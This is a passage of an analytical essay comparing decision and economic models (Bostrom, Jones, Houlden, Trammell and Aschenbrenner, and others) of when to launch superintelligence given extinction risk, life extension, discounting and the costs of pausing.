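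The paper's case for launching almost immediately at a 20% risk depends heavily on when people die, which a constant mortality rate misrepresents. Misuse and war also matter more with the rising rate. An extra percentage point of yearly mortality shortens the 15-year delay by about four years, compared with 2.6 years in the original model (own calculation).

### Discounting, quality of life and risk aversion

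Bostrom then adds a discount rate for later years of life, a difference in quality of life before and after the launch, and risk aversion. The table gives selected delays from his results, all calculated with the constant 2.5% death rate.

| Model | 20% risk, 10% progress a year | 50% risk, 10% progress | 50% risk, 1% progress | 80% risk, 1% progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No discounting | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | Launch now | 14.3 years |
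| 1.5% discount rate | 1.7 years | 10.4 years | 3.0 years | 49.7 years |
| 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29.1 years | 75.8 years |
| 5% discount rate | 3.8 years | 12.5 years | 55.7 years | 102.5 years |
| 3%, life twice as good after launch | Launch now | 6.7 years | Launch now | 27.1 years |
| 3%, life ten times as good | Launch now | 4.1 years | Launch now | 2.6 months |
| 3%, life twice as good, risk aversion | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years | 31.7 years |

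(His undiscounted table also has a misprint. For a 95% risk and 1% progress it gives 14.3 years, but the answer is 31.4, as a commenter noticed and the formula confirms.)

If quality of life is the same before and after launch, discounting always lengthens the delay. It reduces the value of the centuries that a successful launch would add, but has little effect on the value of the next few decades, which a failed launch would destroy. The delay grows most when safety progress is slow. If the risk falls by 1% a year, a 3% discount rate lowers the risk at which launch becomes worthwhile from 69% to 37%, and that further fall in risk takes about 62 years (own calculation).

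If life after the launch is also better, a discounter has a reason to hurry, because waiting postpones the better years. With a discount rate ρ, the threshold becomes

q* = (m0 + ρ − (m1 + ρ)/v)/(m0 + ρ + s)

A higher discount rate ρ raises this threshold and brings the launch forward only if v is greater than 1 + (m0 − m1)/s. At 10% annual safety progress, life after the launch must be more than 1.23 times as good as life before it, and at 1% progress more than 3.4 times as good (own calculations). Whether a higher rate shortens or lengthens the delay therefore depends as much on the speed of safety progress as on the size of the quality difference, to which Bostrom attributes the reversal. In his tables for life twice as good, raising the rate from 1.5% to 5% shortens the delay from 7.7 years to 5.7 at a 50% risk and 10% progress, but lengthens it from 21.9 years to 31.4 at an 80% risk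 and 1% progress.

However good life would be after the transition, a high enough risk still justifies waiting, because a delay of a few years improves the chance of reaching that life. As v grows without limit, the threshold approaches (m0 + ρ)/(m0 + ρ + s), which is 34% at 10% progress and a 3% discount rate. Starting from a 50% risk, the delay falls from 4.1 years when life is ten times as good to 3.6 years when it is infinitely good (own calculations).

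Bostrom models risk aversion by making extra years worth less the more of them a person already has. The value of x discounted, quality-adjusted years is proportional to x^(1 − γ), and his middle setting for γ is 0.26, taken from health economics. At that setting, a life twice as long is worth only 1.67 times as much, so a person would refuse a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying (own calculation). In the 50% example, risk aversion at this level lengthens the delay from 6.7 years to 8.4.

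A γ of 0.26 represents mild caution. In the choice between 40 and 1,400 expected years, it lowers the break-even risk only from 97% to 93%, and lowering it to 50% would take a γ of about 0.8 (own calculations). Applying a γ of 0.26 at that scale is largely guesswork, because researchers can ask people to trade ten years of life against twenty, but nobody has faced a real choice between 40 years and 1,400.

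### Old people, young people and the worst off

The best date for the average person suits few individuals. Suppose the yearly death rate is 0.07% at age 20 and doubles every ten years, roughly as in rich countries. With a 50% risk and 10% progress, a 20-year-old who cares only about living longer should want to wait about 26 years, and an 80-year-old a little over three (own calculations). Bostrom notes that people who are poor or miserable also have reason to favour an early launch, because they have less to lose and more to gain.

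Bostrom then considers prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more when it goes to somebody who is badly off. If the old and the sick are badly off, giving their interests extra weight brings the best date forward. He argues that giving extra weight to people in poor countries doesn't favor a later date. Their populations are younger, and young people can wait longer, but people in poor countries still have fewer years left on average because their lower life expectancy outweighs their younger age.

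Whether the old are badly off depends on how one counts. An 80-year-old has few years left but has already had many. Bostrom rejects the idea that years already lived weaken a person's claim. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 without a treatment, with only one dose available, and finds it implausible that the 10-year-old has the stronger claim. He prefers to count either the years a person has left or the total length of their life. Counting the years left clearly favours an earlier launch. Counting total length also favours an earlier launch in rich countries, where today's children can expect to reach a greater age than today's 80-year-olds will, but whether it does in poor countries is unclear.

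On the "full cup" view, about seventy years make a complete life and further years add little. The old would then gain little from a launch, while the young could lose most of a normal life, so the best launch date would be much later. Bostrom thinks people find this view attractive because old age now brings pain and isolation, which rejuvenation would remove. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that very old people want to go on living, but much weaker evidence of how anyone would value their nine-hundredth year.

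The prioritarian argument also depends on the benefits reaching the worst off. If the rich got rejuvenation decades before the poor, an early launch would expose everyone to the risk, while the people with the strongest claim to the benefits would wait longest for them.

### Whether future people count

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, where Bostrom posted the paper, objects to its starting point. In the comments there, he compares a person-affecting analysis to advice for someone who wants to stay alive and doesn't care how many others they kill. He adds that the same reasoning would have told every earlier generation to bet humanity's survival on slim chances of immortality. The arithmetic supports this. If the prize is 1,400 years of life, then by that reasoning any generation with 40 years left should have preferred a 4% chance of long life and a 96% chance of extinction to carrying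 on as they were.

Bostrom answers that the person-affecting view may be one part of a more complex ethics, though he doesn't endorse it as the whole truth. He thinks it is sensible to work out what each part implies. He also argues that the view describes politics better than the alternative, because governments spend far more on their present citizens than on people who might live in the distant future, and often leave those people with debts.

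Habryka accepts that governments favour the living but says this is very different from being indifferent to extinction. He expects that almost any politician would call it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile and then lived out a happy life. Under the model, this would be a loss only insofar as it harmed people now alive.

Other commenters defended the person-affecting view more directly. One argued that most people care mainly about themselves, their families and their friends, and cited falling birth rates and a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which participants did not find extinction uniquely bad. Another objected to the charge of selfishness, saying that some committed altruists sincerely hold the view because they think people have a duty to help those who exist but not to create additional happy people.

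The second defence is better. Falling birth rates suggest that people want fewer children, but they are weak evidence of whether people would mind if no more children were born at all. The altruist's version does answer Habryka's comparison, because it involves weighing everyone alive equally and not just oneself. But it still assumes that humanity's end matters only through its effects on the living, and many people won't accept that.

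The basic model gives short delays only if people put almost no weight on the future. One commenter on Bostrom's post reran it for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for later generations. With a transition risk that starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the delay before launch rose from 8 months to 11 years, while life expectancy fell from 1,120 years to 1,008. The longer delay would lower the transition risk from 18.6% to about 6% (own calculation). For people willing to give up half their life expectancy, the commenter found delays of at least 28 years in every scenario.

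### What people want besides more years

Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, objects that the model leaves out most of what living people want. They want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end, and they may want to live in a world they understand. The objection holds even if only existing people count, because these are their preferences.

Bostrom suggests that concern for relatives roughly cancels out, since a grandmother might accept a later launch for her grandchildren's sake and a young man might accept an earlier one for his parents' sake. This holds only for relatives who are already alive. Someone may also want their family to continue for generations, and no similar wish favors an earlier launch. Bostrom replies to Kulveit that a desire for the world not to end belongs in an analysis of existential risk, which he set aside. On understanding the world, he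 says that most people already find their technology and institutions hard to understand, and that AI could explain them.

The mathematician Haggstrom makes both objections in *Full speed ahead!*. He also complains that readers will come away with a case for rushing, while the stated focus on existing people lets Bostrom answer any protest by saying he was only exploring one view. Kulveit predicted the same misuse, and Bostrom conceded that it was plausible.

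Parts of the paper are open to this complaint. Bostrom states without qualification that the appropriate analogy for superintelligence is surgery for a fatal condition, although the analogy fits only if the lives of existing people are what matters. He became more cautious in one passage. In the PDF, he in effect calls it "clear" that our life expectancy is higher if superintelligence arrives reasonably soon, while in the forum version he calls this only plausible. He also ends by denying that the analysis supports any particular policy.

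Haggstrom also points out that an immediate launch is optimal in the model in some cases even at a 95% risk. This happens only when safety work makes no progress and the future is not discounted. With a 3% discount rate and no gain in quality, the result for the same case changes to "never launch" in Bostrom's tables.

Haggstrom's most important point is that a heart patient consents to the operation, but a launch would impose the risk on everyone. He wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to agree first, and is shocked that the paper never mentions consent. He suspects that if you asked an average person what chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept in exchange for a thousand-year life, they would find the question absurd rather than answer 95% or even 1%.

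Someone who refuses even a 1% risk of death in exchange for 1,400 years of life either values those years barely more than the 40 they have left or cares about something besides their own lifespan (own calculation). Nothing in the model shows which. Bostrom replies to Kulveit that the patient presumably makes the final decision and the analysis only informs it. This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it leaves open who should decide for eight billion people, when the 20-year-olds and the 80-year-olds among them have reason to want transition dates decades apart.

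### What "doom" means in the model

In footnote 21, Bostrom counts only deaths at launch as doom, so a takeover that killed nobody would not add to the risk. He therefore thinks the tolerable chance of misalignment could exceed 97%, and plausibly be as high as 100% on the model's assumptions. This is correct for life expectancy, but only because the model treats people living under a hostile AI the same as other survivors.

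A second consequence of the footnote is that the model rates a 97% chance that everyone dies the same as a certainty that 97% of people die, because both give the same expected years of life. Most people would be appalled by a plan to kill 97% of humanity so that the rest could live for 1,400 years. Anyone who cares even slightly about the future should think the gamble is worse than that plan, since the surviving 3% could rebuild. So if the plan is monstrous, it is hard to see how the gamble could be acceptable.

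One reply is that selecting people and killing them may be wrong in a way that allowing a risky technology is not, even if the expected deaths are equal. Another is that the certain loss divides people into winners and losers, whereas the gamble treats everyone alike. But both replies rely on moral considerations that the model leaves out. Although they help show that the two cases differ, they don't make a 97% risk any more acceptable.

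### Outcomes worse than death

The worst result in the model is death. One commenter on Bostrom's post argued that near-misses could be worse, particularly if powerful people aligned a superintelligence to themselves and ruled everyone else forever. Another replied that servitude loses its economic purpose once machines do every job better, and that the powerful, who are mostly selfish rather than cruel, might help the poor when it cost them almost nothing. The first commenter answered that people also want to dominate others for non-economic reasons.

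Another commenter suggested that Bostrom left out fates worse than death because he considered them "arcane", his term for considerations such as simulation theory and aliens. But people already suffer such fates in ordinary prisons and wars, and a technology that could keep someone healthy for centuries could also keep a victim alive that long.

The formula can include these outcomes. If one failed launch in ten, instead of killing people, leaves them with 1,400 years of life as bad as ordinary years are good, the launch threshold in the 50% example falls from 18.6% to 16.9%, and the best delay rises from 9.4 years to 10.3. If those years are ten times as bad, the threshold falls to half of the original 18.6%, the best delay is 16 years, and the break-even risk for launching now or never falls from 97% to 49% (own calculations). The result depends on how likely such outcomes are and how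 bad they would be, and the commenters had no way to estimate either.

Waiting helps here only if safety work also makes these failures rarer. Research on making an AI obey its operators could lower the risk of extinction without making the operators less likely to become tyrants.

### Whether the date keeps receding

A model that counts only people now alive seems to lead to endless postponement. Suppose the optimal wait under the model is three years. After three years, the people then alive will have about 40 years left on average, and it may seem that the optimal wait will be three years again.

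In the basic model, the recommended date doesn't recede as time passes, because the threshold stays fixed while the risk falls towards it. In the example that starts at 50% risk, three years of safety work lower the risk to 36% and the remaining delay from 9.4 years to 6.4, so the date stays the same (own calculation). The date recedes only if safety work falls behind schedule or people start living longer.

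The worry is stronger when the death rate rises with age. In 15 years, people alive today would have a death rate of about 1.3%, which is why a planner acting for them would launch then. But by that time, children born in the meantime would also count as existing people, and they would bring the average death rate back down. If the average stayed at 0.75%, each new planner would prefer to wait a little longer than the last one had intended, and the launch would come after 20 years instead of 15, with no further delay (own calculation).

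Bostrom describes how the delay could last longer. If the people who control deployment are never very old or very sick, each new group will have its own reasons to put off the launch. In the extreme case, a committee whose members were always 20 and cared only about their own lifespans would never launch, because their death rate would already be as low as a superintelligence could make it. He expects competition between developers to prevent this, and worries more about a single dominant developer or an international body that is free to choose the date.

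## Economic models of growth and existential risk

In Binder's model, the only reason to launch a superintelligence is to end the danger of waiting. In Bostrom's, the main reason is that people would live longer. Economists have tended to start with economic growth. If AI could make everyone much richer, people lose income each year they go without it, even when nobody dies, so economists ask how much extinction risk that income is worth.

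### Running a dangerous AI

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines a planner who can switch on an AI that raises everyone's consumption by 10% a year, about five times the usual American growth rate. Each year of use also carries a constant chance of killing everybody. The planner chooses T, the number of years to leave the AI on. To keep the model simple, Jones has all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, and the survivors then stay at the higher level of consumption forever. (Jones is an economist at Stanford, and the journal version of his paper appeared in 2024.)

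If using the AI carries a yearly risk k, the transition risk after T years of use is q = 1 − e^(−kT). This k differs from the interim hazard, h, which people face while they wait and which a successful launch lowers. People face k only while they use the AI. A higher h is therefore a reason to launch sooner, while a higher k is a reason to stop sooner or never start. In Jones's model, waiting carries no risk, and its only downside is lost growth.

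Another year of use is worthwhile as long as

k × v < the growth rate

where v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. A typical American estimate puts the life of a 40-year-old with 40 years left at about $10 million, or $250,000 a year, which is roughly six times average consumption. If k is 1%, another year of AI costs 6% of a year's consumption in expected loss of life and adds 10%, so the planner keeps going. As people get richer, an extra dollar matters less to them and a year of life is worth more dollars, so v rises. The planner stops when v reaches 10.

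How soon that happens depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. (Bostrom's γ does the same for extra years of life.) When γ is 1 (logarithmic utility), each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. When γ is above 1, wellbeing can't rise past a fixed limit, however much people consume. At γ = 2, with Jones's other numbers, unlimited consumption would make life only a sixth better than an average American's life today (own calculation).

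| Curvature γ | Best time to run the AI at 1% yearly risk | Consumption afterwards | Total risk of extinction | Best time at 2% yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic) | 40 years | 55 times today's | 33% | None |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 1.57 times | 4% | None |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 1.27 times | 2% | None |

With logarithmic utility and a yearly risk of 1%, the planner accepts a one-in-three chance of ending humanity in exchange for a 55-fold rise in living standards. At 2%, the planner never switches the AI on, because the cut-off is 1.67%, the growth rate divided by six. At 1.5%, the planner runs the AI for less than 7 years, with a total risk of about 10%. At 0.5%, the planner runs it for 140 years, with a total risk of 50% (own calculations). The planner therefore uses a safer AI for so much longer that the total risk rises. At γ = 2 the total risk stays small, at about 5% when the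 yearly risk is 0.5% and under 3% when it is 0.1% (own calculations).

Jones says he made up both values of the yearly risk, so the 40 years is not a forecast. The table shows that two planners who agree on every fact about AI can differ ninefold in how long they would run it, because their values of γ differ.

The answer also depends on income. At γ = 2 and a yearly risk of 2%, the average American should refuse the AI, but someone who consumes half as much should want to run it for more than five years, at a total risk of about 10% (own calculation). Most people in the world consume even less. Jones points out that poor people have more reason than rich people to take the gamble, which matters because the people who decide about AI are mostly rich.

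### When AI also lengthens lives

In a second model, Jones replaces the yearly risk with a single transition risk and has the planner choose between using AI forever and never using it. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table gives the break-even risk, above which the planner should never use AI. An "immediate singularity" means consumption becomes infinite at once.

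| Curvature γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Immediate singularity | Singularity, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When wellbeing has a ceiling, even infinite wealth raises the break-even risk only slightly, from 4.9% to 7.1% at γ = 2. Halving the death rate raises it to 29%. Nearly all of that increase comes from the longer lives, since an AI that halved the death rate and added no growth would still justify a risk of about 26% (own calculation). Jones explains that longer lives and extinction risk are "in the same units". Extra consumption adds little to a person's wellbeing, but a second century of life can be nearly as good as the first.

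This brings Jones's model close to Bostrom's. If AI cut the death rate to Bostrom's 0.07% a year, the break-even risk at γ = 2 would be about 50% (own calculation), still well below Bostrom's 97%. Most of the remaining gap arises because Jones discounts later years at 1% (after allowing for births) and starts from a lower death rate.

Much here depends on the ceiling on wellbeing, which is open to doubt. Houlden (2024), in a post also titled *The AI Dilemma*, relays Philip Trammell's argument that new products may raise the ceiling. A person with unlimited money a thousand years ago couldn't buy antibiotics. If AI invents things as important, economists who estimate γ from people's choices among today's goods will undervalue AI.

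Jones also tries a much lower discount rate, which gives future generations more weight. If AI brings a singularity and no fall in mortality, the break-even risk at γ = 2 drops from 7.1% to 3.1%, because the future lost to extinction counts for more. If AI also halves the death rate, the break-even risk rises to 91%, partly because he holds the birth rate fixed, so a lower death rate makes the population grow faster forever. In another example, he fixes the number of births instead, and doubling everyone's lifespan justifies a risk of up to 50%.

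A planner this concerned about the future accepts a 91% chance of extinction only because the alternative is a world where mortality never improves. If they can wait while safety work removes risk at a rate s of 10%, they should launch only once the risk has fallen to about 5% (own calculation). Jones acknowledges in his conclusion that it may be best to wait until the risk can't be lowered further and apply his calculations then. His break-even risks are therefore the most a planner should accept only when waiting can't lower the risk.

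The same correction applies at his ordinary discount rate. Suppose γ is 2, a launch today carries a 20% risk, s is 10% and waiting is otherwise safe. If AI brings 10% growth and halves the death rate, launching now is better than never launching, but the best delay is about 14 years, when the risk is again down to about 5%. If AI brings only the growth, the best delay is about 31 years (own calculations). Binder's rule happens to give almost the same delay for an interim hazard of 0.1%, although here the drawback of waiting is slower growth rather than danger.

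### Adding a pause

Jones's first model also favours AI because it assumes no growth while the AI is off. Houlden assumes the economy grows by 2% a year without AI and spreads the risk over the years of use. In the case closest to Jones's 40 years, the best length of time to run the AI falls from 37 years to 15. At γ = 2, with 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk, the planner should never switch it on if the discount rate is below 7% (own calculation).

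He then adds a six-month pause for safety work. The AI now brings 30% growth at a 1% yearly risk, and the pause lowers that risk to 0.95% or 0.9%. The pause raises the value of the future by up to 3.27% when γ is low and either the discount rate is low or the risk falls to 0.9%. In his other cases, the pause slightly lowers that value because it delays the growth.

Finally, Houlden lets the planner choose how long to pause, while the yearly risk from use falls by 10% or 20% for each year of waiting. This version is closest to Binder's model, except that s lowers the yearly risk k instead of a one-time risk. Houlden's original table gave pauses as long as 13 years in some cases and no pause in many others, apparently because extra wealth loses its value quickly at higher γ.

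In August 2025 he added a correction because his code had found a local optimum instead of the global one. The new code gives worthwhile pauses in cases that he names. For example, at γ = 2, with a 2% discount rate and a risk that falls by 10% a year, the best pause is about 14 years, though it raises the value of the future by only 1% (own calculation). The value of a pause can thus differ greatly between a few months and a decade, and checking only whether a slightly longer pause would help can miss the better option.

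Houlden warns that pausing makes AI safer only if somebody uses the time for safety work. His model also leaves out Binder's main reason for hurrying, which is that AI could reduce other existential risks, such as war and engineered diseases. Houlden notes that the discount rate can represent these risks, but they then continue at the same rate after AI arrives. A planner who expected AI to reduce them would pause for less time.

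### Moving faster through a dangerous period

In the December 2024 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner ask how the speed of technological progress in general affects civilisation's chance of survival. In their simplest model, the yearly hazard depends only on the level of technology. Each level may bring new dangers, such as engineered viruses, and new protections, such as vaccines.

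Suppose a dangerous range of technology carries an average hazard of 0.5% a year and takes 40 years to cross. The chance of surviving the crossing is 82%. If progress is twice as fast, the world faces the same dangers but is exposed to each for half as long, so the crossing takes 20 years and the chance of surviving it rises to 90% (own calculation).

Moving faster may look riskier to anyone who considers only the next few years. Suppose the hazard is 0.1% a year in the first half of the range and 0.9% in the second half, so that the average is still 0.5%. Over the next 20 years, the slower world faces a total risk of 2%, while the faster world faces nearly 10%, because the faster world reaches the more dangerous half sooner (own calculation). By then the faster world has crossed the whole range, while the slower world still has the more dangerous half ahead. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point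 out that this reverses the usual argument, because in their model it is concern for the short term that gives people a reason to slow down.

Faster growth can improve the chance of long-term survival only if the hazard eventually falls towards zero. Otherwise, catastrophe is certain at any speed, and moving faster only changes the date. Stopping permanently at a dangerous level of technology also makes catastrophe certain eventually. In one thought experiment, a disaster returns the world to the technology of 1924. The yearly danger might be lower than it is today, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again, and enough repetitions would probably kill them. If catastrophe is unavoidable either way, though, stopping at a low level of technology can give civilisation a longer expected life than growth would.

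The result also holds only if every technology speeds up together. It does not support launching a superintelligence early while vaccines and treaties develop at their old pace.

### Buying safety

So far the fall in the hazard is only a hope. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore add a planner who can pay for safety, by banning profitable but dangerous production or by funding services such as pandemic detection. Let A be the level of technology, which also sets the most that people could consume, and let x be the fraction of this that they actually consume. The hazard is proportional to

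A^α × x^β

Both exponents are positive, so better technology makes the world more dangerous unless people spend more on safety. By assumption, β is also larger than both α and 1. In the worked simulation, α is 1 and β is 2. If technology doubles and people keep their consumption where it was, x halves. The better technology doubles the hazard and the extra safety spending divides it by four, so the hazard halves overall (own calculation).

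When people are poor, they value extra consumption highly and the future relatively little, so the planner spends nothing on safety and the hazard rises with technology. Later, people have most of what they want and much more to lose, so the planner begins to give up consumption for safety. If γ is above 1, the hazard eventually falls fast enough for civilisation to have some chance of lasting. If γ is 1 or less, the planner never spends enough on safety, and catastrophe is certain. Economists call a rise followed by a fall a Kuznets curve, and they have found a similar pattern in models of pollution. Here it would explain the "time of perils", when civilisation is advanced enough to destroy itself but not yet rich enough to spend what it takes to prevent that.

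The simulation begins in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. Trammell and Aschenbrenner follow the climate economist Nicholas Stern in setting today's hazard at about 0.1% a year. The planner discounts wellbeing at 2% a year, and γ is 1.5. The hazard peaks about 25 years from now, and the chance of lasting survival from today on is about 65%.

Even in a world with a perfect planner, the chance of catastrophe is 35%. The hazard falls slowly after its peak, eventually by only 0.4% a year, a rate at which it would take more than 170 years to halve. Yet within a century of starting to pay for safety, people would be giving up at least 70% of what they could consume (own calculations). Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Ord's estimate that the world spent about $100 million a year on reducing existential risk as of 2020. They think this figure is far too low because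 it leaves out the cost of regulation and of safety work done for other reasons, but any plausible correction would still put spending far below 70% of potential consumption.

In this model, better technology lowers the total risk because people spend less time at each dangerous level and because those who expect a richer future have more reason to protect it now. But the benefit is small. In the simulation, a jump in technology today equal to ten years of growth raises the chance of survival from 65% to 65.7%. If the jump came from an AI whose launch carried a transition risk of more than about 1.1%, it would reduce the chance of survival (own calculation). Almost every estimate of transition risk discussed so far is higher than that, so this model gives little support to hurrying a risky AI for the sake of general progress.

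The planner's wisdom is also an assumption. Trammell and Aschenbrenner mention an argument by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley that real policy on existential risk is far from optimal, even by the standards of people who care little about the distant future. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also deny that their paper is a case against regulating AI, because in their model, growth makes people safer largely by bringing strict regulation sooner.

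### When safety runs on the calendar

The case for speed can fail if safety improves with time and not with wealth or technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner themselves give a counterexample, in which the hazard is a technology level multiplied by a safety factor that falls with the square of time.

Suppose the hazard starts at 1% a year. If technology grows with the square root of time, the total hazard over all future years is only 0.02, and civilisation has a 98% chance of lasting forever. If progress speeds up so that technology grows with time to the power of 1.5, while safety improves exactly as fast as before, the total hazard is infinite. Civilisation then has an 83% chance of surviving the first century, a 14% chance of surviving 10,000 years and no chance of lasting forever (own calculations).

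Which of these models fits AI depends on what makes people safer. Money can buy more pandemic monitoring this year more easily than it can buy ten years' experience of governing a new technology, or trust between rival governments. Binder's s belongs with the counterexample because it measures how much risk a calendar year of waiting removes. If safety researchers' progress came mainly from having better AI to study, as Bostrom expects just before a launch, holding back AI would also slow progress on safety.

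### Bringing a dangerous experiment forward

Launching an advanced AI also seems more like trying out a dangerous technology than living with one. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cover this kind of risk in a separate model, where the hazard comes from developing new technology. The yearly hazard is proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power ζ (zeta). Doubling the speed makes each year 2^ζ times as dangerous but halves the number of years needed to make the same progress.

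If ζ is 1, the two effects cancel. A series of experiments, each with a fixed chance of destroying the world, carries the same total risk whether people run them over 20 years or 40. In Jones's first model, too, total risk depends on how much AI-driven growth people get, not on when they get it. If ζ is 1.5, doubling the speed raises the total hazard by 41%, and if it is 0.5, the total falls by 29% (own calculations). Never running the experiments is safer than running them at any speed.

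Acceleration looks better if an optimal planner sets policy. With the simulation's values of γ and β, a brief acceleration lowers total risk for any ζ below 5, once the planner has begun spending on safety (own calculation). Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn against relying on this result because it depends partly on one safety measure covering many experiments at once. Testing wastewater for new diseases works regardless of how many laboratories are active, but each laboratory needs its own protective equipment. AI safety work may be of either kind, depending on whether a method carries over from one system to the next.

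A real launch would add its own transition risk to the ordinary state risk. If the world that needs 40 years to cross its dangerous range at 0.5% a year then faces a launch with a 5% transition risk, its chance of getting through both is 78%. If it crosses in 20 years and the launch is just as safe, the chance is 86%. But if haste makes the launch more dangerous, the advantage shrinks, and it disappears once the transition risk reaches 14%. Safety work that lowered the transition risk by about 5% a year would bring it from 14% to 5% over the 20 years lost, so losing that work would be enough to cancel the advantage (own calculations). Bringing a launch forward leaves its transition risk unchanged only if s is zero, and Binder denies that it is.

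### Whether the danger ever passes

Speed helps only in cases where the hazard eventually falls nearly to zero. Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree with Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, that people have mostly asserted this fall without defending it. In an online discussion, Thorstad argues that the supposed pattern is strange, with risk moderate for a while, rising now, and soon dropping to almost nothing forever. He says few quantities in nature behave like that, and without some explanation he would put the probability of this pattern below one in a million.

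Thorstad considers the Kuznets curve the best available attempt at an explanation, according to a summary of his *High Risk, Low Reward*. But he was judging a 2020 version of the model, written by Aschenbrenner alone, in which consumption drives the risk. The worst dangers plausibly come from technology, so consuming less may not reduce them much, since a society that lived modestly could still know how to make a deadly virus.

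Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply in a footnote that their new model withstands this criticism. They have a point, because technology now raises the hazard directly whenever people keep consuming the same share of what they could. But the fall in the hazard still depends on assuming that β is larger than α, which means that a society can always lower the hazard by spending all its new wealth on safety. They acknowledge that if this is false, catastrophe is certain unless consumption falls to zero. A participant in the discussion of Thorstad's paper had similarly suggested that the 2020 model's conclusions come from assuming that safety research cuts risk exponentially and fast. *Existential risk and growth deep dive 2*, a critical review of that version, also finds that catastrophe becomes inevitable if the growing scale of the economy adds danger much faster than safety work can remove it.

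The model improves on an unexplained hope by making a definite claim about what protection money can buy, but nobody has good evidence for that claim. It seems believable for pandemics, because filters, vaccines and monitoring all get better with spending. It is much less clear how any amount of money would protect people from a hostile superintelligence that already exists.

Thorstad's condition that the hazard stay low "forever" matters less in a model that counts only people now alive, because they need it to stay low only for their own lifetimes, however long AI makes those. The condition matters most on an impersonal view, where the stakes are vast only if the hazard stays low forever.

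### Learning before adoption

The planners in these models know the risks from the start, but in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024), society learns over time how harmful a new technology is while many sectors decide whether to adopt it. The best policy is gradual adoption, usually slow at first and then faster. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, a technology that improves faster should be adopted more slowly, because mistakes do more damage. Jones notes that the case for delay in this model depends on the damage being partly irreversible. Unregulated companies adopt at the wrong pace because they don't bear all the harm. Applying a uniform rule to every sector helps but generally can't fix this completely.

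The value of learning how risky a system is can be large even in Binder's simple set-up. Suppose that a launch today is equally likely to carry no risk or a 40% risk, and that safety work lowers any risk by 10% a year. With an interim hazard of 0.1% a year, the best fixed date is 30 years away and gives a 96.1% chance of a good outcome, just as for a known risk of 20%. If researchers could find out by year 5 which kind of system it is, people could launch a safe system in year 5 and a dangerous one in year 37. The chance of a good outcome would rise to 97.5%, and the average delay would fall from 30 years to 21 (own calculations).

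Joshua Gans (2024), a different economist from Gan, objects in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* that people may not learn about harms by waiting. If regulators discover problems mainly by watching AI in use, faster adoption reveals them sooner, and the case for speed is stronger still when people can withdraw a system that turns out badly. Gans also stresses the harm done by uncertain rules, citing a finding that patenting of implants fell by 35% after a possible extension of product liability law.

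His argument is persuasive for a hiring tool that might discriminate or a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, because people can detect the harm, compensate the victims and switch the system off. It can't apply to the launch of a superintelligence that might kill everyone, because nobody would be left to learn from the failure. Whether it supports the early release of weaker systems depends on how much people can learn from their failures about stronger ones, and on how much releasing them adds to h in the meantime.

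## When a delay changes the risks it is meant to balance

In Binder's model, waiting a year changes only the launch date. The interim hazard, h, stays the same, and the transition risk, q, still falls on schedule. Bostrom concedes that his own models treat the date as something somebody can choose, although nobody fully controls it. To delay superintelligence, companies or governments have to hold back people who want to build it, and how they do so can change h, q and the rate of safety progress, s.

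Economists use the term "second best" for situations in which the ideal policy can't be achieved and a step towards it may leave people worse off than doing nothing. Bostrom applies the idea to pauses, since a badly run pause could do more harm than good even though a perfectly run one might help.

### How much harm a one-year pause can absorb

Suppose a launch today would carry a 20% transition risk and s is 10%. A one-year pause lowers the risk to 18.1%, so the chance of a successful launch rises from 80% to 81.9%. The pause is worthwhile unless the hazard h during that year exceeds about 2.35%. If h would be 1% without the pause, the pause can add up to 1.35 percentage points to it before launching at once becomes the better choice (own calculations).

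A pause can also make the later launch more dangerous, slow down safety research or fail to end. The table shows how much of each harm, on its own, would cancel the benefit of a one-year pause (own calculations).

| Effect of a one-year pause | Break-even if h is otherwise 0.1% | Break-even if h is otherwise 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Adds to the hazard during the year | 2.25 points | 1.35 points |
| Adds to the transition risk at the later launch | 1.8 points | 1.1 points |
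| Lowers s from 10% | to 0.4% | to 4.1% |
| Lets a careless rival launch at a 40% risk | 8% chance | 5% chance |
| Never ends | 2.2% chance | 1.3% chance |

Small harms from a pause can together cancel its benefit. With h at 1%, a pause that adds half a percentage point to the hazard and half a point to the later transition risk is still just worthwhile, but a further 0.3% chance that it never ends cancels the remaining benefit (own calculation). Nobody can estimate these effects that precisely. The margin is this small because a year of progress at 10% removes only about two points of transition risk. If the year halved that risk instead, the pause would be worthwhile at any hazard below 11.8% (own calculation).

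### How a pause can backfire

Bostrom lists fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. He doesn't estimate how likely they are, but most would change h, q or s.

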